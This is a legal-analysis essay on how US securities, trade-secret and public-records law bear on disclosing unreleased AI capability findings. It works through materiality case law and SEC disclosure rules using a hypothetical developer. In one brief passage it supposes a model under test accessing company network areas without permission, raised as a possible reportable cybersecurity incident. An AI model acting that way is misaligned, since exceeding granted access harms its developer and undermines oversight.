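# Securities law, trade secrets and the disclosure of unreleased AI capabilities

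## The findings, the companies and the laws involved

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually test a new model and use it internally before they sell access to it, a period that can last months. During that time, the developer knows what the model can do, how reliably it can do it, and what its successor will probably be able to do. Almost nobody outside the company has this information. Three bodies of US law affect who may learn it and who must be told. Securities law governs what a company tells investors and when. Trade secret law protects confidential business information that is valuable because competitors lack it. Freedom-of-information law lets the public obtain government records, including documents that companies have submitted. Other jurisdictions have counterparts to all three, though the differences can be important.

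A capability finding is anything a developer or an outside evaluator has learned about an unreleased model's abilities. Suppose that in March a developer has a finished model that only its own staff can use. Engineers give the model a week and a supply of computing power to improve the training code for the next model, and it succeeds. The same job took five specialists most of the winter. The company's safety policy lists this task as a capability threshold, which is a level of ability set in advance that triggers duties when a model reaches it. Here the duties are tighter security and a written risk assessment. Perhaps sixty employees know the result, but shareholders and the government office that has a testing agreement with the company do not. The outside evaluators start work in April, and the public will hear of the model in June if the launch stays on schedule. Meanwhile, the finance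 department is drafting the quarterly report, two executives had been planning to sell shares, and a cloud company that owns a large stake has asked how much computing capacity the developer will want next year.

The example is invented but not far-fetched. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its prospectus in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, reviewed it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He concluded that the core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. This is one reader's summary of a very long document. If it is right, a test of whether a model can do AI research is also a test of the business plan, and investors would probably want to know the score.

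### What exactly there is to disclose

People who argue over whether a company should "disclose the result" often mean different things by it. A company can say in one sentence that its model crossed the threshold. That gives a rival little help in doing the same, although knowing that it is feasible is useful to anyone deciding where to spend a research budget. For shareholders the news is both good and bad, because the model is better than they supposed, but the company now has security work to do and may have to postpone a launch.

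The score shows how well the model performs. A model that succeeds nine times in ten has different commercial prospects from one that succeeds once in ten, and anyone who has the scores of earlier models can plot the trend. But a score means little without a description of the test method, including the tasks, the grading rules, and the tools and computing power the testers allowed. Publishing the tasks makes a test much less useful, because developers can then train models on them. If the ability is hazardous, as some are in biology, publishing the tasks may also be dangerous. The method may also belong to the outside evaluator rather than the developer.

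In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, lists information that companies could reveal before a large training run begins (Belfield, 2025). It includes the model's expected capability level, whether the model will approach a risk threshold, the dates of training, the amount of computation and a description of the data. Researchers have found fairly regular relations, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it, so a forecast that is out of line with the other figures would prompt questions. Belfield counts this as a benefit for governments. Competitors could use the same relations to estimate a model's performance, and he expects companies to treat even training dates and computing budgets as commercially sensitive, since they hint at release dates, performance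 and costs.

A rival would most want the training method behind the result, which consists of the data, the algorithms and the many settings that took months of expensive trial and error to find. Investors and safety officials can usually learn what they need without knowing the method.

One internal memo may well contain all five kinds of information, some of them in the same paragraph. The decision is therefore usually about which passages go to whom, rather than about the whole document.

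### Which developers have public shareholders

A developer's disclosure duties under securities law depend largely on whether its shares trade on a stock exchange. Alphabet (the parent of Google and Google DeepMind), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been listed on Nasdaq for years. All four train their own AI models and also have very large businesses in advertising, retail, software or cloud computing.

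Two developers joined them in 2026. SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, earlier in the year and raised about $75 billion from the public in June, according to NPR's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). SpaceX had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on May 20. A finding about Grok therefore now belongs to a company whose shareholders have also invested in rockets and a satellite network.

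Anthropic took longer. On June 1 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26, so for nearly five months the SEC had a prospectus that ordinary investors could not read. During the offering, Anthropic also told investors that it had met one of its own capability thresholds. On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, above the expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). When trading began the next day, the shares opened at $111.50, touched $114.99 and were back near $95 by early afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record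 IPO* (2026). The same article puts the sum raised at $81.3 billion, the largest ever.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still a private company. It announced a confidential draft of its own on June 8 but had not made a final decision on timing, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing "everything happening with safety" in an interview that Garfinkle (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The company now plans to go public in 2027, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

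The Chinese developers Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba and Tencent, far larger companies that train models alongside their shopping, cloud and gaming businesses, are also listed there. Hong Kong's rules on when a company must disclose information differ from the American ones.

Listed companies own large stakes in private developers, so the line between the two groups is less clear than this suggests. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025, a figure that later funding rounds will have changed. Amazon and Google were early backers of Anthropic, and their accounts reflected changes in its value well before it had a share price. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding, Fortune (2026) reported, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing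 the stake after a funding round. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the offering and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Both projections predate the final price. Most of these partners' shares carry no ordinary vote, but their overlapping roles still create a difficulty. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". When the cloud company in the example asks about next year's capacity, the developer is therefore talking to an investor, customer, distribution partner and competitor at once.

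News about a private developer can also move the shares of companies that do business with it. On December 4, 2026, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%. As Forlini notes, Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so the whole drop can't be attributed to OpenAI. Revenue is not a capability finding, but the *Journal* partly attributed the flat revenue to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, and an investor who had known in advance how testers would respond to that model would have had an advantage.

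### What each body of law is for

American securities law works mainly by requiring disclosure. The SEC does not judge whether a company is a good investment, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the usual notice that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy, which is the company's responsibility. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of shares to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 adds regular reports afterwards and prohibits fraud in the purchase or sale of any security. The prohibition also covers private companies, so OpenAI may not mislead investors in a funding round even though its shares are not publicly traded. For a securities lawyer, the March test raises the questions of whether investors have the truth about everything material, meaning roughly what a reasonable investor would consider important, when the company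 has to speak, and whether some investors hear it before others. An SEC rule called Regulation FD restricts companies with registered securities from giving such information to selected market participants first. US companies have no general duty to publish every material fact as soon as they learn it.

Trade secret law, by contrast, protects secrecy, because a company has less reason to spend heavily on learning something if a departing employee can take the knowledge to a competitor. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state statutes, the owner can sue a person who takes a secret by improper means or breaks a confidence. Information qualifies only if it is valuable because it is not generally known and the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unlike a patent, a trade secret does not stop a rival from independently developing and using the same training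 method, and the protection ends permanently once the owner publishes the secret.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which dates from 1966, is meant to let citizens see what their government is doing. It applies only to federal agencies, so a developer does not have to answer requests itself, but its documents can be requested once an agency obtains them. A journalist, an investor or a competitor's law firm can ask for a document without giving a reason, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. Developers will rely most on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has obtained from a person or company. A lawyer therefore needs to establish whether an agency has the record and which passages the exemption covers. States have their own public-records laws.

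### Where the three pull apart

Investor protection favors equal and truthful disclosure, while trade secrecy depends on silence, and a report to government may become a public record. The developer in the example can face all of these problems within a week. If it announces the score, every investor learns of it at the same time, but so does every competitor. If it keeps quiet, it has to be careful about what else it says. An executive who tells a conference that models "might one day" help with AI research, when one already has, is giving investors a false picture. A private briefing for the cloud company under a confidentiality agreement may keep the secret, but it leaves one large shareholder knowing more than the others. And if the developer sends its risk assessment to a federal agency, it no longer fully controls whether the contents stay confidential.

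Separating the kinds of finding is useful because only some create a conflict between informing investors and protecting trade secrets. A company can often disclose that a model has crossed a threshold without revealing much that is secret, and withholding the training method usually does investors little harm. Scores and forecasts are harder to handle because investors and competitors both want them, largely to work out who will be ahead next year.

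Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives its directors some room to consider the public's need to know, but the company must still follow all the rules above.

### Proposals to require milestone reports

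Developers now mostly weigh these considerations for themselves, and several writers think that they should not. In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in *Time* magazine that a developer should tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in the developer's own safety plan, regardless of when the model is released. Kokotajlo was later the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which the leading company's internal models are months ahead of anything the public has seen.

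Belfield would have disclosure start even earlier, before training, and would give different audiences different amounts of detail. He builds on voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and promised fuller details to trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield argues that the burden would be slight, because a company that keeps its other commitments will have made these forecasts anyway. That seems right about the paperwork, but about the harm from losing secrecy he says only that costs and benefits must be weighed case by case. The legal backing has also weakened since he wrote, because the government has rescinded President Biden's Executive Order 14110, whose reporting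 requirements he cites.

California's governor asked for advice on the same subject in 2024. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed testing before release among the areas where outsiders know too little. It endorsed no particular bill. It favored published information that independent evaluators can verify, with protection for whistleblowers, and advised legislators to base disclosure thresholds on what they want disclosure to achieve.

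Under the three bodies of law, who receives a disclosure in these proposals matters at least as much as what triggers it. A public notice of the kind Ball and Kokotajlo want would reach all investors at once, but it would end the secrecy of whatever it revealed. A confidential report to government keeps the finding from competitors for now, but it leaves shareholders uninformed and puts the document in files that anyone may ask to see.

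## Deciding whether a capability finding is material to investors

Most of a developer's duties under US securities law depend on whether the information is material. If the March test result is immaterial, the company can leave it out of the quarterly report and need not stop the two executives from selling their shares. If it is material, the company needs legal advice on both decisions. Materiality does not by itself oblige a company to publish anything, but it is usually the first question to settle. The leading cases concern a takeover vote, merger talks and a cold remedy, so anyone advising a developer has to reason from them by analogy.

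### What a reasonable investor would consider important

The definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). A TSC shareholder sued over what had been left out of a document asking shareholders to approve the sale of all the company's assets to National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC. The appeals court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not change anyone's vote, as long as a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available.

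The total mix mattered in that case. Northway complained that the document did not disclose that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it did disclose that National owned 34% of TSC, that nobody else owned more than 10% and that half the directors were National's nominees, so the Court would not treat the missing title as obviously important. A capability finding also has to be judged against what investors already know. One more test showing that a developer's models do a growing share of its research adds little if the developer has been telling investors so for a year, but it adds a good deal if the developer has described such work as a distant prospect.

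The opinion also shows that an accepted fact can be material even when people disagree about what it means. TSC and National argued that nobody really knew who controlled TSC. The Court answered that leaving out the 34% stake and the five nominees would have been materially misleading whether or not they amounted to control, because that kind of influence plainly matters to shareholders. Developers will often be in a similar position. Staff may all accept that a model did the job in a week but disagree about whether it crossed a threshold, perhaps because the testers gave it more help than usual.

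### Results that may come to nothing

Many capability findings matter because they may lead to a product, a delay or a lead over a rival. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such uncertain events in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although its managers had been discussing one with Combustion Engineering since 1976. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. The Court adopted the *TSC* definition of materiality for that rule and held that whether a possible merger is material depends on how probable it is and how much it would matter to the company.

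This balancing test comes from a 1968 appeals court decision about Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company whose first drill hole at a site in Ontario had struck remarkably rich ore. One test run of an AI model is comparable to one drill core. A geologist who has seen the core knows much more than the market does, even though it does not prove that there is a mine.

The Court rejected Basic's proposed rule that merger talks become material only once the parties have agreed on price and structure. One argument for the rule was that earlier news would mislead investors, since many talks collapse. The Court quoted another judge's reply that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". Investors can presumably also understand that a good test result does not always become a product. The Court held that the need for secrecy in negotiations may bear on when a company has to speak, but is irrelevant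 to whether an investor would care. A developer therefore can't call a finding immaterial because it is a trade secret. If anything, a result the developer wants to hide from competitors is likely to be valuable to shareholders. The Court also refused to adopt a clear line just because managers would find it easier to follow. The obvious equivalents in AI would be the release date or the company's formal decision that a model has crossed a threshold, and it would be unwise to rely on either.

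To judge how probable a merger was, the Court suggested looking for signs that people took the prospect seriously, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. For an AI developer, similar signs might be a special board briefing, a changed launch date or a large new order for computing capacity. Share dealing by insiders can also indicate that information is important. An event can be material even if it is not more likely than not to happen. The Court cited with approval an earlier case in which talks were material although the merger was "still less than probable".

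The analogy to merger talks is weaker for predictions about future models. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide how its approach applies to other speculative information, such as earnings forecasts, and a prediction of what next year's model will be able to do is more like an earnings forecast than like merger talks. The March result is an easier case because the test has already happened and only its consequences are uncertain.

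### How strong the evidence has to be

AI test results often rest on little data, because long tasks are expensive to run and graders are scarce. In the March example, the model attempted the job once and succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate from a few percent to 100%. A cautious scientist would want twenty attempts before saying much about the rate, and a company might want the same evidence before telling investors.

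In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a company's argument that reports of harm from its product could not be material to investors unless the number of cases was statistically significant. Matrixx sold a cold remedy, Zicam, which made up about 70% of its sales, according to the investors who sued. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. Matrixx nevertheless told investors that the business had "very strong momentum", and later raised its forecast of revenue growth from over 50% to 80%. In January 2004 a news agency reported that the Food and Drug Administration was looking into the complaints, and the shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97, or nearly 12%. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, the Court reasoned that doctors and regulators act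 on evidence that is not statistically significant, so reasonable investors sometimes will too.

This does not make every surprising result material. The opinion, as quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Noses the Door Open a Bit Wider for Plaintiffs*, requires "something more" than the existence of a report, which can come from the report's "source, content, and context". Statistical significance also remains relevant, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*. For a capability finding, the source might be an experienced outside evaluator or one enthusiastic engineer. The content includes whether the model did the whole job or a simplified part of it. The context would include the results of earlier models and what the company did next, and I think a court would find the company's actions the most telling.

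If the security team has started tightening controls because of the March result, the company's lawyers will struggle to argue that the evidence was too weak to matter to investors.

### The 5% rule of thumb

Accountants have long treated an error of less than 5% as probably immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this as a first step but not as a complete test. In its opening example, a company's errors overstate net income by 4%, and the staff says managers may not assume this is immaterial. A small misstatement can matter if it hides a change in a trend or a failure to meet analysts' expectations, turns a loss into a profit, raises executives' pay, affects compliance with regulations, or concerns a part of the business that management has presented as important. In practice, managers also dismiss errors well above 5% on the ground that earnings were unusually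 low that year.

The bulletin gives the views of SEC staff and is not a rule. It covers misstatements in financial statements, and a footnote excludes events that matter to investors for non-financial reasons. A test score is not an entry in the accounts, so the bulletin applies to it only by analogy, but its list is still a sensible set of prompts. A developer that has told investors its future depends on AI research has presented that work as important, whatever share of current revenue it brings in.

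### Two worked examples

Both examples use a company of roughly Anthropic's size, worth $1.5 trillion with quarterly revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The other figures are invented.

In Hypothetical A, a test suggests a 10% chance that an unreleased model will lead to a product that adds $100 billion to the company's value.

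0.10 × $100 billion = $10 billion, and $10 billion ÷ $1,500 billion ≈ 0.7%

In Hypothetical B, the model may have crossed a safety threshold, and there is a 40% chance that this will delay its release and cost $5 billion in revenue.

0.40 × $5 billion = $2 billion, and $2 billion ÷ $17 billion ≈ 12%

On these figures B looks far more important than A, although the sum at stake is a fifth of the size, because A compares value with value while B compares revenue with one quarter's revenue. The $2 billion in B is 6% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was about $33.2 billion, and about 0.1% of the company's market value. Lost revenue is also different from lost value. Customers who can't buy in June may buy in September, so that the company loses little, or they may sign with a competitor and stay there for years.

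Multiplying probability by magnitude also hides how severe the loss could be. A 1% chance that the company will be ruined is an expected loss of only 1% of its value, yet hardly any investor would call that risk unimportant. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court called for balancing probability and magnitude, and quoted an advisory committee's view that materiality cannot be translated "into a numerical formula". The product is useful only as a check on intuition.

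These calculations also leave out what investors already believe. Suppose that in A the share price already reflects an 8% chance of the new product. The finding then raises the expected value by only $2 billion. If investors had been assuming a 30% chance, the same finding lowers it by $20 billion, or 1.3% of the company's value. The developer has to compare the finding with the market's expectations, which it can estimate only roughly from analysts' reports and its own past statements.

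A single test can produce both hypotheticals, since a model good enough to make a valuable product may also be good enough to cross a threshold. SEC staff tell companies to consider errors separately as well as together, and the same approach makes sense here. An investor who expects a quick launch needs to know about the delay, even if a better long-term outlook offsets it.

Materiality also depends on the company's size, because *Basic* measures magnitude against the whole of its activity. The $10 billion in A would be 20% of the value of a developer worth $50 billion. A finding about Grok might be decisive for a company that made nothing else, but it matters less at SpaceX.

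### What share prices can prove

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, which cut its market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors feared that a cheap and capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek meant developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Several share price falls in 2026 followed news about Anthropic, which was still a private company. Thomson Reuters shares fell about 16% on February 3 after Anthropic released a tool for legal work. Shares in CrowdStrike, a security company, fell about 8% on February 20 after Anthropic announced a tool that finds flaws in software.

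A leak in March is more relevant because it concerned a model that Anthropic had not released. *Fortune* reported on a draft announcement, left where outsiders could find it, that described the model, Mythos, as far ahead of others in cybersecurity. Shares of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each fell roughly 6% on March 27, when nobody could yet buy the model and neither company had lost a customer to it.

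These falls show that professional investors treat news about capabilities as a reason to trade. That is legally relevant because the SEC staff accept that past volatility after a certain type of disclosure can help show what investors consider important. But the staff also call the market's likely reaction, by itself, "too blunt an instrument" for deciding materiality.

The DeepSeek case shows why it is hard to attribute a share-price movement to a capability finding. The model had been public for a week when Nvidia fell, and the shares recovered about 9% the next day. It is unclear how much of the fall reflected the model's abilities, its reported cost or alarm. Other news can also affect the price, as it did when Nvidia fell in December 2026. Analysts try to correct for this by subtracting the movement of the wider market or the industry, but that works badly when the same news has moved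 the whole industry.

A flat share price proves even less, because investors may have expected the news, or the company may have published something else that offset it. The price also can't reflect a finding that is still secret. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about disclosure in general. Share prices reflect only information the market already has, so they can't reveal what companies have failed to disclose.

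The 2026 falls also show that a finding can matter more to other companies than to the developer. A model that finds software flaws cheaply might add a percent or two to a large developer's revenue while threatening a security company's main product. A customer that has built its whole service on the developer's next model may suffer more from a three-month delay than the developer does. Materiality is specific to each company's investors, so a test result that is immaterial to the developer's shareholders can be highly material to another company's. The sixty employees who know the March result are therefore a concern even if the developer's own shares would barely move, because they could trade in other companies' shares.

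### Whether a capability can be material by itself

Strauss and colleagues think that disclosure should follow the effects of AI on a company's operations, customers or financial results, "not abstract capabilities". They propose a new reporting requirement for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans or an outage that interrupts a service. A change in a model would be reportable only if it meaningfully affected the business. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue more bluntly that corporate filings should include the risks that come from competition for profit, not stories of runaway superintelligence.

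There are good reasons for this view. Courts and investors know how to assess lost customers, but few know what a benchmark score means. Companies are also tempted to advertise. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to classify AI-related reports that US companies had filed between November 2022 and September 2025. About two thirds were positive in tone, and safety rarely came up. A duty to report capabilities might simply produce more promotion, along with the avalanche of trivia that worried the Court in *TSC*.

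The contrary view is that a capability can change a company's value before it affects operations. Texas Gulf Sulphur had not sold any of the new ore when its drill core came up, and biotechnology companies gain or lose much of their value on trial results years before they have a drug to sell. The reaction to the Mythos leak suggests that investors think about AI models the same way. The argument is strongest for developers whose strategy, like Anthropic's on Mowshowitz's reading, is to use AI to build better AI.

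Under current law, it seems that a finding can be material before it has had any effect, because *Basic* counts effects that are merely possible. Strauss and colleagues cite that test but require that an effect has already occurred. Their requirement may be a sensible trigger for an incident report, but it would be too narrow as a definition of what is material. The two positions are also closer in practice than they first appear. Strauss and colleagues say a company should consider reporting when there are changes in how often a model produces harmful output or users get around its safeguards, and both are nearly measures of what a model will do.

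The main disagreement is over findings with no visible connection to money. If a model gains four points on a benchmark that customers ignore, and nobody at the company can explain how this would affect sales, costs or the launch date, the result is probably immaterial. But the March result bears directly on the next model's cost and timing, and the crossed threshold may delay the launch. A careful lawyer would treat the March result as material unless investors already expected as much.

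## Deciding whether a US-listed company must disclose it

If the developer's shares trade in New York and its lawyers decide that the March result is material, the company may still not have to disclose it, because federal securities law imposes no general duty to disclose every material fact. A duty arises when an SEC form requires the information, when the company sells shares to the public, or when it has said something that would mislead investors without the information. Separate rules apply to anyone who trades while holding the information.

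Stock exchanges ask companies to disclose more. Nasdaq tells its listed companies to promptly publish any material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares, except in unusual circumstances. A company may wait if early disclosure would harm a legitimate business aim and it can keep the information confidential. Shareholders generally can't sue over a breach of a listing rule. The rule matters most when news leaks or the share price moves for no apparent reason, because Nasdaq can then halt trading and press the company for an announcement.

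### Silence and half-truths

*Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.*, a 2024 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a company whose subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 the UN's maritime agency adopted a 0.5% sulfur limit for shipping fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this fuel had declined, and its shares fell 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the limit as a known trend, and that its silence therefore violated Rule 10b-5.

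The Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits false statements and half-truths, meaning accurate statements that leave out something investors need in order not to be misled. It does not prohibit a pure omission, where the company says nothing on the subject, even if another rule required it to speak. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The decision limits private lawsuits but leaves the duty to disclose intact, because the SEC can still punish a company for leaving out information that SEC rules require.

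A developer that has never discussed AI research with investors can therefore more safely stay silent about the March result than one that has discussed its research at length. This gives lawyers a reason to advise saying little. But AI companies constantly talk about their models, so most disputes will probably be about half-truths. Courts apply Rule 10b-5 to any public statement that investors could be expected to rely on, including blog posts and interviews as well as filings.

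### What the SEC's forms ask for

Between its regular reports, a US company must announce certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The SEC's list of events includes bankruptcy, a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, the departure of a chief executive and, since 2023, a material cybersecurity incident. It does not include a new model capability or a model crossing a capability threshold. A company may announce either voluntarily under Item 8.01, the catch-all for other events.

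A capability finding can still lead to an event on the list. If the March result persuades the developer to sign an unusually large contract for computing capacity, the developer may have to report the contract, even though it did not have to report the test. If a model under test accesses parts of the company's network without permission, the developer may have a cybersecurity incident, because the SEC's definition covers unauthorized activity that puts systems or data at risk, whoever or whatever causes it. The four days then start when the company decides that the incident is material, a decision it must make without unreasonable delay.

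Companies have less freedom to stay silent in their quarterly and annual reports. Moab relied on Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements. Item 303 requires managers to discuss known trends or uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on revenue or income, whether good or bad. "Reasonably likely" is a lower threshold than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remotely possible". Under the SEC's guidance, managers first judge whether the event is reasonably likely to happen. If they can't tell, they must assume that it will happen and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely.

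Item 303's test differs from the one in *Basic*, so a 1% chance of ruin may be material and still fall outside the item. The item would probably require disclosure in the earlier Hypothetical B, the 40% chance of a costly delay. The case for disclosure is weaker in Hypothetical A, the 10% chance of a valuable new product. Because the item is about effects on the business, the company could describe a likely delay and its cost without publishing a test score. It would have to describe the cause carefully, though, because blaming "scheduling" for a delay caused by a crossed threshold would be a half-truth.

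Item 105 requires companies to describe the material factors that make an investment in them speculative or risky. Companies give the full set of risk factors in the annual report and must then disclose any material changes in each quarterly report. Many write only one sentence in the quarterly report, stating that there have been no material changes.

### Stricter liability when a company sells shares

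Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that SEC rules required, or one needed to keep the document from misleading them. In *Macquarie*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted this wording with Rule 10b-5, noting that Section 11 creates liability for a failure to speak. Investors can therefore have a Section 11 claim if a registration statement leaves out a known trend, even though they may have no claim under Rule 10b-5 if a quarterly report omits the same trend.

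Buyers do not have to prove that the company was careless or meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that manage the offering can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot. Buyers must show that their own shares were sold under that registration statement, which is easy just after a first listing and harder once other shares enter the market. Damages can reach the full offering price, so a company that raises tens of billions of dollars risks a very large liability. The people drafting the registration statement therefore need to see test results that arrive even in the week before it takes effect.

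### Warnings about risks that have already occurred

According to a shareholder complaint, Google discovered in the spring of 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers for three years. Its legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would draw regulators' attention and that it "almost guarantees" Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to testify before Congress. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that privacy concerns "could" damage its business, and it stated in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story in October, and Alphabet's shares fell three days in a row.

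The trial court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, revived the claims about the two quarterly reports in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). It held that a warning about what "could" or "may" happen can mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the flaw before filing. The judges did not think fixing the flaw removed the consequences for a business built on users' trust, and the memo had described other weaknesses. Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to decide whether risk factors must cover past events, but the Court declined to hear the case. In September 2024 a judge approved a $350 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet $350 Million Investor Accord, Legal Fees Approved* (2024).

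The Supreme Court took up the issue in *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank*. Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to user data could harm its business. Investors said the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of users. The Court agreed to decide whether such a warning is misleading even if the past event poses no known risk of future harm, as A&O Shearman's *United States Supreme Court Dismisses As Improvidently Granted A Putative Securities Class* recounts. After hearing argument, it dismissed the case in one sentence. The dismissal left in place a Ninth Circuit ruling in the investors' favor, as Mann (2024) explained in *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute*.

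After the case returned to the trial court, Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California allowed the claims about the original misuse of data to proceed, including those based on the risk factors, but rejected claims that Facebook had concealed continuing misuse (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2026). Facebook argued that the press had already reported the original misuse. The judge found that most of the articles mentioned it only in passing, and that in some of the others the companies had denied having a relationship. A developer therefore can't assume that a leaked test result counts as disclosure. Facebook also argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors buried in a long filing drafted by lawyers. The judge answered that the whole purpose of these filings is to inform the market. He decided only that the investors may continue with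 their case, not that Facebook committed fraud.

Courts elsewhere may be more lenient. In an unpublished 2015 decision about Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit held that a warning of future harm generally would not mislead a reasonable investor about the present. The Ninth Circuit declined to follow that decision. But Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft are all based in California or Washington, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the federal courts. SpaceX, which is based in Texas, is the main exception.

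### Opinions that leave out their basis

A developer may prefer to state its position as an opinion, for example that it does not believe any of its models has reached a threshold. The Supreme Court considered such opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and other companies were legal. The federal government later sued it, alleging kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong.

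An opinion can still mislead if the company omits material facts about what it knew or how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. One of the Court's examples was a company that declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer. The company does not have to report every doubt. Omitting one junior lawyer's disagreement would not necessarily mislead investors if six senior colleagues had approved. *Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but the Ninth Circuit has since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

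By the same logic, a developer could usually leave out one engineer's doubts. Saying "we do not believe the model has reached the threshold" would be much riskier if the developer had an outside evaluator's written conclusion that the model had reached it. The statement would also be much riskier if the developer had never run the test, since investors would assume that it had some basis for its belief.

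### A worked example: "may" in May

Suppose the developer filed its annual report in February with this risk factor: "Our models may in the future reach capability thresholds set out in our safety policy, which could delay releases and increase our costs." That was true in February, but in March the internal test shows that a model has reached one of those thresholds. Anthropic had to revise a similar warning during its share offering. The hypothetical developer is already public, and its next quarterly report is due in May. The draft contains the usual statement that there have been no material changes to its risk factors.

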